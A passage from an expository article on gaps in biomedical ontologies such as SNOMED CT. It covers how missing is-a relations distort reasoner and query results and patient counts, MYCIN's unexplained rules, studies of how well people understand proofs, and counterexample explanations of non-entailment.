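| Names and definitions in irregular regions | NCI Thesaurus, 2023 | 100 | 20 | 17 |
| Names, main nouns and roles in irregular regions | NCI Thesaurus, 2019 | 55 | 55 | 29 |

The acceptance rates are not directly comparable, because the judges and samples differed. For the 982 candidates, Abeysinghe and colleagues drew a random sample from two branches, clinical findings and procedures, and counted a relation as valid only if two experts, both of whom co-wrote the paper, agreed. The two branches held 824 of the candidates, so about 650 of those would be real at the same acceptance rate. One of the same experts judged the 20 cases from the NCI Thesaurus alone, all from the branch for drugs and other substances. Specialists at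 the National Cancer Institute reviewed all 55 candidates in the last row, and the thesaurus has since incorporated the 29 they accepted.

Some of the rejected proposals revealed existing errors instead of gaps. Seven of the 55 candidates led the specialists to wrong is-a relations already in the thesaurus. Similarly, the program of Abeysinghe and colleagues proposed that accidental poisoning with fenoprofen, a painkiller, was an accidental poisoning by an antirheumatic drug. The experts rejected this proposal, which the program had made because SNOMED CT incorrectly listed fenoprofen poisoning under antirheumatic poisoning.

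Editors have filled many of the confirmed gaps. In their study of patient queries, Hao and colleagues pooled 812 relations that experts had accepted in six audits of SNOMED CT editions from 2015 to 2022, including the 89 in the table. By September 2023, SNOMED CT contained 368 of them (45%), either directly or through intermediate concepts.

Adding a missing relation may also require adding a missing concept. One audit suggested placing benign ganglioneuroma of the abdomen, a tumour of nerve tissue, under "neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen". The editors created a new concept for benign tumours of those nerves and placed the ganglioneuroma under it.

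Hao, Abeysinghe and colleagues (2023), in *Logical definition-based identification of potential missing concepts in SNOMED CT*, searched directly for missing concepts in small irregular regions of the March 2021 US edition. They took pairs of fully defined concepts with no is-a relation between them and identified what their definitions had in common. If no existing concept had that shared definition, it became a candidate. This produced 30,313 definitions. A language model trained on existing concepts then proposed names for them, leaving 23,031 named candidates.

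A program, rather than an expert, checked these candidates by looking for support in a large collection of medical vocabularies, the biomedical literature and a later edition of SNOMED CT. It found support for 2,312 of them, or 10%. The other 90% remain unconfirmed. Some may be combinations that no clinician needs, while others may be sound concepts with poor names, since the model produced the correct name for only 11,549 of 36,146 existing concepts in a test.

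### Why the total is unknown

When a method proposes missing relations, the number that experts accept is a lower bound on the number of gaps, provided that the experts are right. Counting every proposal could overstate the gaps, because some proposals are false. Estimating the total would require knowing what share of the real gaps the method finds, and that would require a complete list of gaps, which Abeysinghe and colleagues point out does not exist. They assume that well-built ontologies have far fewer missing relations than existing ones, but this is a judgement rather than a measurement.

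Each method also excludes much of the ontology. The search that gave 982 proposals looked only inside irregular regions and only at possible parents with at least one role statement. It would have missed M, because Arthritis has no role statement in K1 to K4. It also ignored synonyms and treated singular and plural forms as different words. The search for missing concepts skipped primitive concepts, although these are where a reasoner most needs help. Replacing parts of names in an edition only six months newer yielded more than three times as many proposals as the search in irregular regions, so the number of proposals depends heavily on the method.

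### Incompleteness by design

One counterargument is that description logics are designed to handle incompleteness. Under the open-world assumption, a missing axiom only leaves a question open, so editors can publish what they know and add the rest later. People use SNOMED CT, for example, even though it is incomplete.

The reply is right about the logic, but it does not help a user interpret an unanswered question, because a reasoner returns "not entailed" for both M and an absurd claim.

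Editors cannot mark a finished part of an EL ontology as complete. To state that the recorded kinds of knee arthritis are the only ones, an editor would need an axiom of the form "every case of knee arthritis is one of these or one of those", which EL cannot express. SNOMED CT's editors could declare a branch complete only in the documentation, where a reasoner cannot use it.

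## What a gap does to a reasoner's answers

A gap in an ontology makes a reasoner miss some conclusions, but it does not by itself create false ones. Adding an axiom can only remove models, so it never cancels a conclusion. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Let O be the complete ontology, with only true axioms, and let O′ contain only some of those axioms. O entails everything that O′ entails, so everything that follows from O′ is true.

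A reasoner's proof can rest on a false axiom, and a gap in the ontology can hide the error. Suppose an editor mistakenly adds KneeJoint ⊑ HipJoint. If the ontology also states that nothing is both a knee joint and a hip joint, the reasoner will report that no knee joint can exist, and the editor will look for the mistake. Without that disjointness axiom, the reasoner finds no contradiction and classifies every knee joint as a hip joint.

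### When "not found" becomes "no"

The guarantee also covers only what a reasoner derives, but many programs that use an ontology treat the lack of a derivation as an answer. *Towards A More Reasonable Semantic Web* (2024) quotes a 1977 paper by the logician Raymond Reiter, who described closed-world answers as resulting from "failure to find a proof".

Suppose a clinic uses K1 to K4 and has three patients. Ada's record lists knee osteoarthritis, Ben's lists knee arthritis and Cleo's lists a broken wrist. The clinic's program also follows a default rule, one that applies unless something is known to the contrary. Under this rule, the program assumes that a patient's knees are healthy unless the record shows knee arthritis.

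| Question | Answer with K1 to K4 | Answer after adding M |
|---|---|---|
| Who has knee arthritis? | Ben | Ada, Ben |
| Who does not have knee arthritis? | Ada, Cleo | Cleo |
| How many patients have knee arthritis? | 1 | 2 |
| Whose knees do we assume are healthy? | Ada, Cleo | Cleo |

Adding a true axiom extended the incomplete answer to "Who has knee arthritis?", as the proof guarantees. But the other three answers were wrong, and the program withdrew them when the axiom was added. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Monotonic Logic* (2001) describes such inferences as tentative, since the reasoner may have to retract them when it receives more information.

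A strict open-world reasoner would name nobody in reply to "Who does not have knee arthritis?" It would leave out even Cleo, who has a broken wrist, because nothing in the ontology rules out that Cleo has knee arthritis too. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a query for Nobel Peace Prize winners who are not US citizens, for which neither a closed-world nor an open-world reading is much use. The closed-world reading returns many names, while the open-world reading returns none because any winner's US citizenship might be missing from the data.

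A count of named individuals can be too high even as a minimum. Krötzsch, Simančík and Horrocks point out in *Description Logics* that most description logics allow two names to refer to the same individual. If an ontology states that the patients Ada and Ben have knee arthritis, "at least two patients have knee arthritis" follows only if it also states that Ada and Ben are different people.

SNOMED CT's query language has operators that make the closed-world assumption, treating anything not recorded as false. SNOMED's *Exclusion and Not Equals* explains that MINUS subtracts one set of concepts from another, for example everything under "edema of trunk" from all lung disorders. A lung disorder that belongs under "edema of trunk" but lacks the link stays in the result. Another operator selects findings with no recorded tissue changes of a given kind. In the 2022 edition, a search for joint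 disorders with no inflammatory changes would have returned knee osteoarthritis, because its entry listed only degeneration.

Researchers define some patient groups by excluding a concept and its subtypes. One definition in *Evaluating the impact of alternative phenotype definitions on incidence rates* covers cerebral infarction, a stroke caused by a blocked blood supply, but excludes lacunar infarction, a small stroke deep in the brain, and its subtypes. If a subtype lacked its is-a relation to lacunar infarction, patients with that subtype would wrongly remain in the group.

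### Alerts that depend on finding nothing

Medical reminders often depend on something being absent from a patient's record. *Measuring agreement between decision support reminders* (Dixon, Simonaitis and colleagues, 2014) compared two systems on the same 405 visits to clinics in Indianapolis. One rule prompted the doctor to measure a patient's blood pressure if the record had no reading from the past 12 months. One of the systems, a remote service, recognised only the code for "systolic blood pressure", while the clinics stored their readings under the code for "systolic blood pressure, sitting". A sitting reading is a blood pressure reading, but the service had no link between the codes, so it flagged these patients as overdue.

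The remote service issued this reminder at 211 visits and the clinics' own system at 93. At 127 visits only the remote service issued it. Dixon and colleagues identify the codes as a cause but do not say how many of the 127 cases resulted from the codes. The service's engineers later expanded the set of codes it recognised.

A wrong inclusion has the opposite effect. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who were not taking any drug to help them quit. Its list of these drugs included every product containing varenicline. In 2021 US regulators approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, the drug database automatically added it to the list, and the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. At several hospitals, eye drops containing timolol, a beta-blocker,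 suppressed alerts that recommended beta-blockers for heart patients.

When a rule raises an alert because it finds nothing, a missing link produces a false alarm and a wrong link suppresses a real one. The suppressed alarm is harder to notice. Doctors' complaints about several needless alerts in the series led engineers to the faults, but one of the paper's authors discovered the varenicline fault only after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

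One remedy is to record negative facts explicitly. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* notes that a record listing no allergies may mean that the patient has none or that nobody entered them, and recommends documenting "no known allergies" as a fact of its own.

Another approach is to declare which parts of the data are complete. If a database's list of Marie Curie's doctoral students is marked as complete, for instance, a program can safely conclude that anyone not on the list was not her doctoral student. Without such a declaration, some systems assume that if the data gives at least one value for a property, it gives all of them. Razniewski and colleagues report that this is often true. For SNOMED CT's 2022 entry on knee osteoarthritis, however, the assumption would have turned "degenerative" into "degenerative and not inflammatory", which the editors no longer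 believe.

According to *Partially Finite Model Reasoning in Description Logics Extended Version* (2026), combining open-world description logics with closed-world rules also makes reasoning take more computation and can make it undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every question correctly.

### How many patients one missing relation can cost

Hao and colleagues used real medical records to measure the effect of gaps. Their data set had 567,441,527 diagnosis records for about 7 million people, from more than 700 hospitals and 7,000 clinics in the United States. Some diagnoses used SNOMED CT codes, and others used two versions of the International Classification of Diseases, which the researchers translated into SNOMED CT. They examined 407 missing is-a relations that experts had confirmed in earlier audits and 48 is-a relations that a physician had judged false.

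A query for a concept C returns N(C), the set of patients with a diagnosis of C or of anything below it in the hierarchy. Suppose A ⊑ B is missing. The query for B should then have returned the patients in N(A) as well. Recall is the share of the correct patients that the query found:

recall = |N(B)| / |N(A) ∪ N(B)|

If A ⊑ B is present but false, the query returns patients who do not belong. Precision is the share of the returned patients who do:

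precision = |N(B) − N(A)| / |N(B)|

The vertical bars stand for the number of patients in a set. The table shows some of the published cases.

| Relation | Fault | Patients returned | Patients after correction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoarthritis of knee is-a arthritis of knee | Missing | 47,552 | 660,907 | Recall 0.07 |
| Lesion of joint is-a finding of lesion | Missing | 2,165 | 1,605,587 | Recall 0.001 |
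| Infected traumatic blister of trunk is-a traumatic blister | Missing | 29,808 | 29,885 | Recall 0.997 |
| Cerebellar ataxic gait is-a cerebellar gait | Missing | 33,246 | 33,249 | Recall 0.9999 |
| Toxic encephalopathy is-a toxic metabolic encephalopathy | Inaccurate | 192,904 | 153,319 | Precision 0.79 |
| Finding of thought content is-a disturbance in content of thought | Inaccurate | 212,681 | 8 | Precision 0.00004 |

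If knee osteoarthritis counts as knee arthritis, as the experts judged, the query for knee arthritis missed 613,355 people, or 93% of those it should have found. In keeping with the proof, the missing relation added no wrong patients to the 47,552 the query did find. But a researcher who used that count to estimate how common knee arthritis is would get about 0.7% of the people in the data set instead of about 9.4%. A search for patients without knee arthritis would have wrongly included all 613,355.

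The missing relation for cerebellar gait, an unsteady walk caused by damage to the cerebellum, made the query miss only three patients. Either few people had the narrower diagnosis, or nearly all who did also had another diagnosis that matched the query. The size of a loss therefore can't be predicted from the missing axiom alone, because it also depends on the records.

### When a gap and an error meet

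The score oversimplifies the case of encephalopathy, a general disturbance of brain function. The 2023 edition placed both toxic encephalopathy and metabolic encephalopathy under "toxic metabolic encephalopathy", as if that name meant "toxic or metabolic". The experts rejected both relations and judged that the reverse of one was missing, so that toxic metabolic encephalopathy should be a kind of toxic encephalopathy. Their judgment makes sense if the name means "toxic and metabolic".

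Hao and colleagues report that, with this relation missing, the query for toxic encephalopathy found 67,908 of 192,904 patients, a recall of 0.35. But that total includes patients added by the false relation for metabolic encephalopathy. Without the false relation, the total is 68,056, so the missing relation accounts for only 148 missed patients and the recall is 0.998.

(This calculation assumes that the corrected totals keep patients who qualify through another diagnosis. The precision formula, taken literally, would remove them, but the published figures do not fit that reading: subtracting all 67,908 patients with toxic encephalopathy from 192,904 would leave 124,996, not 153,319.)

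Adding the missing relation without removing the false ones would also have led a reasoner to a new false conclusion, that metabolic encephalopathy is a kind of toxic encephalopathy. The proof still holds, because this conclusion depends on a false axiom that was already there. But a correct addition can spread an existing error to new conclusions.

### How the loss spreads and how averages hide it

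If the relation A ⊑ B is missing, queries for B and every ancestor of B omit the patients in N(A), except those who reach the queried concept by another route. Every concept below A loses the same connections, so the gap affects more concepts the higher A is in the hierarchy.

Without M, a reasoner cannot derive five is-a relations in the knee ontology. Four of them place osteoarthritis and knee osteoarthritis under both arthritis and joint disease. The fifth is KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis, which depends on the definition K3. If the ontology described 20 joints in the same way as the knee, 62 relations would be missing without M (two for osteoarthritis itself and three for each joint), and one new axiom would restore them all.

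The fifth relation also shows that a loss can extend beyond Arthritis and its ancestors, because KneeArthritis is below Arthritis. Hao and colleagues count the effect of a missing relation only on B and its ancestors, so their measure applied to M would include the queries for arthritis and joint disease but not the one for knee arthritis.

Two averages combine the results for B and its ancestors. The macro-average is the mean recall of the queries. The micro-average is the total number of patients the queries found divided by the total they should have found. The query for knee arthritis alone has a recall of 0.07, but including its ancestors gives a macro-average of 0.87 and a micro-average of 0.97.

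Both averages are high because queries for broad ancestor concepts miss few patients. A patient with knee osteoarthritis, for example, usually has other diagnoses that place them under a very general concept. The micro-average is higher than the macro-average because the broadest concepts also have the most patients. In the most extreme published example, the query for "superficial injury of pelvic region" found only 4 of 4,616 patients, because abrasions of the region were not linked to that concept. The macro-average was still 0.94, which is what one would get if 17 of 18 queries missed nobody. The micro-average was 0.9999, but someone studying pelvic injuries needs the recall of the pelvic injury query itself.

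The study's statistical tests give little idea of the size of the losses. The median score was significantly below 1 for both kinds of fault (P < 0.001), but a missing relation can only lower recall and an inaccurate one can only lower precision, so any change had to be a reduction. The P-value for precision, 1.862645 × 10⁻⁹, is 1/2²⁹, which is the value the test gives whenever 29 scores all fall below 1, however slightly.

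### How far the results generalise

The data set covers people in the United States who had COVID-19 or another acute respiratory illness, or took a COVID-19 test, so its mix of diagnoses may differ from that of other populations. The researchers also dropped diagnoses whose codes had no SNOMED CT equivalent.

The 407 relations are not a random sample of all gaps, because the audits relied largely on similarities between concept names. Gaps between concepts with dissimilar names might lead to more or fewer missed patients. Hao and colleagues also simulated gaps by treating 400 randomly chosen existing relations as missing, and again found a significant loss of recall. However, relations that editors included may differ from those they overlooked.

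The results also depend on the edition of the ontology. In *Real-World Use of Controlled Terminologies, Ontologies, and Vocabularies for Evidence Generation*, members of a large research network reported that changes to SNOMED CT's hierarchy altered the sets of concepts they used to select patients. The same query can therefore return different patients after an update, even if no medical records have changed.

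Finally, the study tested only single-concept queries. Real definitions of patient groups often combine several concepts and exclude others, as the stroke definition does, so a missing relation could cause one part of a query to leave out patients who belong in the group and another part to let in patients who don't.

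## Correct answers whose reasons are missing

Missing knowledge can do harm even when every answer is right. A program may reach a true conclusion by valid steps and display those steps, although nobody has recorded the knowledge that justifies them. This happened in the 1970s with MYCIN, a medical program.

### How MYCIN answered "why"

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN to advise doctors on diagnosing and treating infections. Its knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules from medical experts. Many rules carried certainty factors, numbers that represent how strongly the conditions support the conclusion. The program worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism behind an infection. It looked for rules that could settle the goal, then tried to establish whether their conditions held by using further rules or asking the user.

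When MYCIN asked a question, the user could type WHY to see the rule that needed the answer and the goal that the rule served. Typing WHY again showed the next goal up. HOW showed which rules, or which of the user's answers, had established a fact. These commands needed little extra machinery. Scott, Clancey and colleagues argue in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that if the rules adequately show why a program acted, printing them in English can serve as an explanation.

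In one session, MYCIN asked whether a patient was a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences against infection. The user typed WHY three times and got this chain:

1. A patient who is not a compromised host is not immunosuppressed.
2. A patient who is not immunosuppressed has not received corticosteroids.
3. If a patient with bacterial meningitis is receiving corticosteroids, the cause may be one of three bacteria, including *E. coli*.

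The chain shows what the question was for, but it gives no reason why steroids should point to those bacteria.

Clancey (1981), in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, reports that formal evaluations had shown MYCIN's success at diagnosis despite the omission. But when he used the same rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students, it could present a rule but could not justify it.

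### The tetracycline rule

One of MYCIN's rules prohibits prescribing tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a patient under 8 years old. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that as a newcomer to the project he knew what all the rule's words meant but could not understand why it was correct.

The rule leaves out both a mechanism and a consequence. The drug settles in developing bone, and it blackens the permanent teeth. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, spells out the steps between the child's age and the advice:

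1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds in the growing bones.
3. The teeth become discoloured.
4. Discoloured teeth are an undesirable change to the body.
5. The doctor should therefore not give the drug.

The rule alone is enough to keep tetracycline from a child with a mild infection. But if the infection could kill the child and the drug would cure it, a doctor has to know the reason for the rule to decide whether stained teeth are the lesser harm.

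Not every rule needs so much explaining. Clancey sorts MYCIN's rules by the kind of justification behind them:

| Kind of justification | What connects the condition to the conclusion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | The properties of a class | An organism with a certain shape, stain and response to oxygen may be *Bacteroides*. |
| Cause | A causal process | Tetracycline harms young children. |
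| World fact | Common knowledge | A male patient is not pregnant. |
| Domain fact | A definition in the field | A drug that the gut absorbs poorly was not given adequately if the patient swallowed it. |

Clancey thinks it is enough to name a property, a world fact or a definition, but a causal rule requires more because the reader wants to know about the process. Some causal rules rest on a correlation that medicine has not yet explained, so the explanation is missing from the science as well as from the program.

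### What the steroids rule leaves out

The last rule in the chain above, which Clancey calls the steroids rule, reads in full:

- If the infection is meningitis,
- and only circumstantial evidence is available,
- and the infection is bacterial,
- and the patient is receiving corticosteroids,
- then the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* (0.1).

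Clancey identifies three kinds of knowledge that a teacher would need to explain it.

**Support knowledge** is the reason the rule is true. Steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live harmlessly in the body can cause an infection.

**Structural knowledge** places the rule's terms in a hierarchy. Taking steroids is one of several ways to become a compromised host. The three bacteria are all gram-negative rods, a group identified by stain and shape, and are an unusual cause of bacterial meningitis. The steroids rule is therefore a special case of the broader rule that a compromised host with bacterial meningitis may have an unusual organism.

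**Strategic knowledge** is the plan that makes the rule relevant at a given moment. A doctor who has settled on bacterial meningitis next considers anything that would widen the list of possible causes, and so asks about the patient's defences. MYCIN had such a plan only at the level of its main goals. Below that level, it often asked one question before another simply because someone had entered the corresponding rule earlier.

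The missing structural knowledge most resembles a gap in an ontology. Clancey points out that no statement in MYCIN recorded that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Another rule linked a white blood cell count below 2.5 directly to the same three organisms. To explain it, Clancey had to supply the concepts in between: a low count is leukopenia, leukopenia is a form of immunosuppression, and an immunosuppressed patient is a compromised host, whom the body's own bacteria can infect. MYCIN had no entry for leukopenia. It could make the diagnosis without one, so the gap caused no visible problem until someone asked for an explanation.

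### The same fault in an ontology

Suppose an editor notices that K1 to K4 do not place knee osteoarthritis under knee arthritis. Instead of adding the missing axiom M (Osteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis), the editor states the conclusion directly:

S: KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis

The reasoner now gives the right answer, and a search for knee arthritis returns the right patients. But when a user asks why knee osteoarthritis is a kind of knee arthritis, the justification (the smallest set of axioms that suffices) is {S}, which only repeats the claim. The proof also consists of S alone and has no steps.

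S also distorts the explanations of other conclusions. From S (knee osteoarthritis is knee arthritis) and K3 (all knee arthritis is arthritis), the reasoner can derive that knee osteoarthritis is a kind of arthritis. The justification {S, K3} is valid, but it reverses the explanation a doctor would give, which is that the disease counts as knee arthritis because it is an arthritis and affects the knee.

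A missing intermediate concept causes a smaller jump. Suppose the ontology has no concept Osteoarthritis, so that K1 and M cannot exist, and the editor writes KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis in their place. With K2 and K3, the reasoner can again derive that knee osteoarthritis is knee arthritis, and the proof correctly uses the site of the disease. But it passes from the knee disease to arthritis in general without mentioning osteoarthritis, the bridge concept between them. Without that concept, an ontology that covered 20 joints would need 20 separate axioms, and no explanation would show that the axioms hold for the same reason.

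Adding the proper axioms later does not always solve the problem. If the ontology contains K1 to K4, M and S, the conclusion has two justifications, {K1, K2, K3, M} and {S}. The procedure that deletes axioms one at a time finds only one of them. If it tries deleting K1 first, the conclusion still follows from S, so K1 stays deleted, and so does every other axiom except S. The procedure returns the informative set only if it tries deleting S before K1, K2, K3 and M, which has a one-in-five chance if the order is random.

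Any axiom that an editor states directly is a justification for itself, unless it is true by logic alone, so hand-entered links are a common source of shallow explanations. In SNOMED CT, for example, rheumatoid arthritis has no full definition, so a user who asks why a disease is a kind of rheumatoid arthritis will get back the link that an editor entered.

A definition can supply the reason instead. Schiller, Schiller and Glimm, in *Testing the Adequacy of Automated Explanations of EL Subsumptions*, use a case with the same structure as the knee example. Their ontology defines an esophageal pathology as a pathological condition located in the esophagus, and a digestive system pathology as one located in a part of the gastrointestinal tract. A third axiom places the esophagus in that tract. From these, their program writes a short English argument, based on the disease's location, for why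 every esophageal pathology is a digestive system pathology.

Still, every explanation ends in axioms that the ontology does not explain. If a user asks why osteoarthritis is a kind of arthritis, an ontology that contains M can only return M. SNOMED CT's editors recorded osteoarthritis as inflammatory, so a reasoner can now derive the relation and show why it holds. Auditors had reported a missing link between the two knee diseases. Adding that link, an axiom like S, would have recovered the same patients but would not have recorded the inflammation.

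A one-axiom justification is not always a fault, either. K1 is the axiom that knee osteoarthritis is osteoarthritis, and few readers would want to know more. Clancey's distinction between causal rules and definitions applies here too, but a reasoner cannot tell the two kinds of statement apart because both are written with ⊑.

### Do the reasons matter if the answers are right?

Clancey reports that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. By this standard, MYCIN's explanations were about as good as those of many of the people who wrote its rules, which counts against Clancey's own demand. When physicians did offer a reason, they did so slowly and tentatively, which suggests that they had not been reasoning through the hidden steps. Those steps are nearly the same for every patient, so an expert loses nothing by skipping them.

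Adding the missing reasons would not necessarily have made MYCIN a better diagnostician. A doctor can rarely observe how bacteria entered the body and travelled to the site of infection, and often works out the route from the diagnosis. Clancey concludes that causal principles help doctors check a diagnosis or recover when they get lost, but do not drive ordinary medical reasoning.

The reasons behind a rule become necessary when a case is atypical. Clancey describes an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus that patients normally encountered only by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley. Unusual winds had carried it to the city. A rule that linked the disease to travel would have failed, but someone who understood how people catch it could have explained the new cases by the same mechanism.

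An ontology has no exceptions of this kind, because an axiom such as S applies to every case of knee osteoarthritis. In an ontology, the reasons matter mainly when editors change their minds. Suppose an ontology contains both M and S, and the editors decide that osteoarthritis is not an arthritis and remove M. The reasoner still places knee osteoarthritis under knee arthritis, because S does not depend on M. If they had relied on M alone, removing it would also have removed the conclusion.

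Recovering lost reasons also takes a long time. When Clancey's team reorganised MYCIN's rules into a new program, NEOMYCIN, they needed many hours with the people who wrote them to work out what the parts of each rule were for.

Deciding how much to record is harder. Clancey notes that one can always divide a causal step into finer ones, and that a full account of the tetracycline rule soon reaches the theory of chemical bonds. He thinks an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a concept they already know. Most people stop at discoloured teeth because they already understand why black teeth are undesirable.

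But a satisfying explanation can be false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat glucose", which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had discredited this explanation by the time Clancey wrote, though it still helped students remember the sign. The reason recorded for a rule therefore needs checking as much as the rule does.

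Ten years later, Clancey gave up the idea that a justification is objective evidence for a rule. In the 1993 retrospective he treats it as a design rationale, a record of why people changed a model and what was wrong with the previous version. People can produce any number of such rationales, for or against the same rule, as circumstances change. The SNOMED CT editors' note on osteoarthritis fits this description. It explains why they dropped the old account of the disease, but it does not prove the new one. On this view, filling in the missing reasons tells a reader what the authors were thinking and where to object, but not whether they were right.

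### When people cannot follow the reasons

An ontology can also contain every reason for an answer and still fail to explain it to users. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) say in *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* that justifications alone are often not enough. Several studies have tested how well people follow proofs.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) reports a study in which 16 students who knew some logic received four medical proofs. Each proof led to a surprising conclusion, such as that amputating a finger is amputating a hand. The proofs were long or short, and were presented as either a tree of formulas or text. Students rated the short versions as easier in both forms, and their experience with logic did not change which form they found easier. But ratings can mislead. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt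 and colleagues, reports that the researchers had to exclude one person who called the proofs easy without having understood them.

That paper also describes three larger online studies that measured understanding with test questions. The researchers replaced medical terms with invented words or letters, because some students had spotted a suspicious axiom without reading the proof.

| Participants | Task | Average score |
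|---|---|---|
| 101 | Decide which statements follow from some axioms, and fill a blank in a proof | 15.99 out of 24 |
| 173 | Answer questions about four proofs in invented words | 2.36 out of 12 |
| 108 | Answer questions about two simpler proofs in letters | 2.30 out of 6 |

The 173 participants tended to rank trees as more comprehensible than texts, but they scored no better with trees. Letting people unfold a proof step by step made no difference to their scores either.

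These low scores do not show that proofs are useless to the people who maintain ontologies. About 60% of the 173 participants in one study had never worked with even basic logic. Everyone got the same payment, and several people finished in under 15 minutes, although the average was 51 minutes in that study and 44 in the one with 108 participants. More importantly, none of the studies compared proofs with bare justifications, so it remains open whether the intermediate steps help at all. Alrabbaa and colleagues list this question as future work.

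People trained in logic disagree about which proofs are clear. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten people who often work with description logics. Comparing a detailed proof with a higher-level one that hides some of the inferences, six found the higher-level proof easier, one preferred the detailed proof and three saw no difference. With another pair of proofs, seven found the steps of a detailed proof easier to understand than those of a more condensed one. But they were divided on whether a long proof with simple steps is better than a short proof with difficult ones, and some preferred short proofs for the overview they give.

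The same researchers compared two proof-generating programs on 327 conclusions from biomedical ontologies. The program that wrote out more of the reasoning produced proofs that were 90% larger on average, but their average step was only 10% simpler.

In July 2026, *In the Heart of the Beholder*, by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, tested whether experts in a subject need fewer steps in a proof. Each of the 95 participants studied two proofs, one of them after watching a video about its subject. The researchers expected the video to make people click less, finish sooner and find the proof easier, but the experiment produced no statistically significant result. In follow-up interviews, people with experience of a subject reported less difficulty than novices. These reports are suggestive, but they describe how hard a proof felt, not how well people understood it.

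Schiller and colleagues report an earlier experiment on single steps. Participants read all the inference rules in plain English but accepted some as correct far more readily than others. How well people understood individual rules also predicted how well they understood arguments that combined two of them. A reader can therefore fail to follow even a short proof because of one unfamiliar step.

### Three failures with different repairs

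The knee ontology can fail to explain its central conclusion in three ways, depending on what it contains and who is reading.

| Contents | Answer to "Why is knee osteoarthritis a kind of knee arthritis?" | Failure | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 to K4 | None, because the conclusion does not follow | No explanation | Add M |
| K1 to K4 and S | S | Shallow explanation | Add M and remove S |
| K1 to K4 and M, with a reader who cannot read the formulas | A valid proof in three steps | Explanation too complex to use | Present the proof differently |

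Better presentation helps only in the last case. Evonne, a program for displaying proofs, lets users list the terms they know and then doesn't explain axioms that use only those terms. Other programs turn formulas into sentences. Applied to S, either method would only restate the original claim, perhaps more readably.

Some of these failures are also easier to detect than others. A program could list every conclusion whose justification is a single axiom, but a person would have to decide which of these, like K1, need no further reason. Finding proofs that are too complex takes tests with readers, because nothing in the ontology identifies them.

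Measuring explanations by their length would fail to detect a shallow one. Some tools search for the smallest proof, and if an ontology contains both M and S, the smallest proof is S alone. The students' preference for short proofs does not support choosing S alone, because their short versions merged easy steps and dropped trivial ones but still started from the axioms that gave the reasons.

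## Explaining why something does not follow

Clearer proofs do not help when the conclusion a user expects has no proof. If a doctor asks whether knee osteoarthritis is a kind of knee arthritis, a reasoner with only K1 to K4 returns "not entailed". It returns the same answer for an axiom that the ontology contradicts, so the doctor cannot tell whether the answer means "false" or "not recorded".

A reasoner can separate the two cases by adding the proposed axiom to the ontology and checking whether the result still has a model. If it has none, the ontology contradicts the axiom, and a justification for the contradiction explains why. For example, the absurd axiom KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis contradicts the ontology once we add that no knee joint is a joint disease and that some particular individual is a knee joint. The explanation consists of those two additions and K4.

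An undetermined axiom has no such explanation, because nothing in the ontology rules it out. In an ontology written purely in EL, every axiom that does not follow is undetermined. Researchers explain why such an axiom does not follow by showing a situation in which it is false, by finding axioms that would make it follow, or by comparing the case with a similar one in which the conclusion does follow.

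### A situation in which the conclusion fails

A counterexample to C ⊑ D is a model of the ontology in which something belongs to C but not to D. Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues (2023), in *Why Not?*, describe Evee, a set of plug-ins for Protégé that builds counterexamples and displays them as graphs. One of its methods aims for small models. Applied to KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis, its rules work like this:

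1. The program creates a thing d and puts it in KneeOsteoarthritis.
2. K1 then puts d in Osteoarthritis.
3. K2 requires d to have a knee joint as its site. The program reuses an existing thing if this causes no contradiction and does not make d an arthritis. The only existing thing is d, and it qualifies, so d becomes its own knee joint.
4. No other axiom applies, and d is not in Arthritis.

A disease that is its own joint is absurd, but it satisfies K1 to K4, so the ontology is also missing a disjointness axiom. Adding "nothing is both a knee joint and an osteoarthritis" would rule this model out. Adding "nothing is both a knee joint and a joint disease" would not, because without M the reasoner cannot infer that d is a joint disease. With the first axiom, the program must create a separate knee joint k. In the resulting model, d is a knee osteoarthritis in an ordinary knee but is not an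 arthritis, which a doctor can immediately see is wrong.

Alrabbaa and colleagues found the same effect in a tutorial ontology about pizza from which they had removed some axioms. They asked Evee why a "spicy American" pizza did not count as a spicy pizza. The counterexample contained a topping that was both mozzarella and tomato, because no axiom stated that cheese toppings and vegetable toppings are disjoint. Evee lets the user add such an axiom and recompute the graph. This makes the pizza more realistic, but classifying it as spicy requires other axioms.

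Large models are hard to read, so another of Evee's methods shows only the relevant part. It can place an example of C beside an example of D and keep only the conditions that the ontology imposes on D but not on C. For KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis, it omits the knee joint, which both diseases have, and shows only that KneeArthritis is an arthritis.

An unrealistic counterexample proves that the ontology lacks some true axiom, but not that the proposed axiom is true. For example, the proposal Arthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis is false because some people have arthritis of the hip. K1 to K4 do not specify a site for arthritis in general, so the program can build a counterexample in which arthritis affects no joint. This is medically impossible, which shows that the ontology is missing the axiom Arthritis ⊑ ∃site.Joint.

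### Axioms that would supply the conclusion

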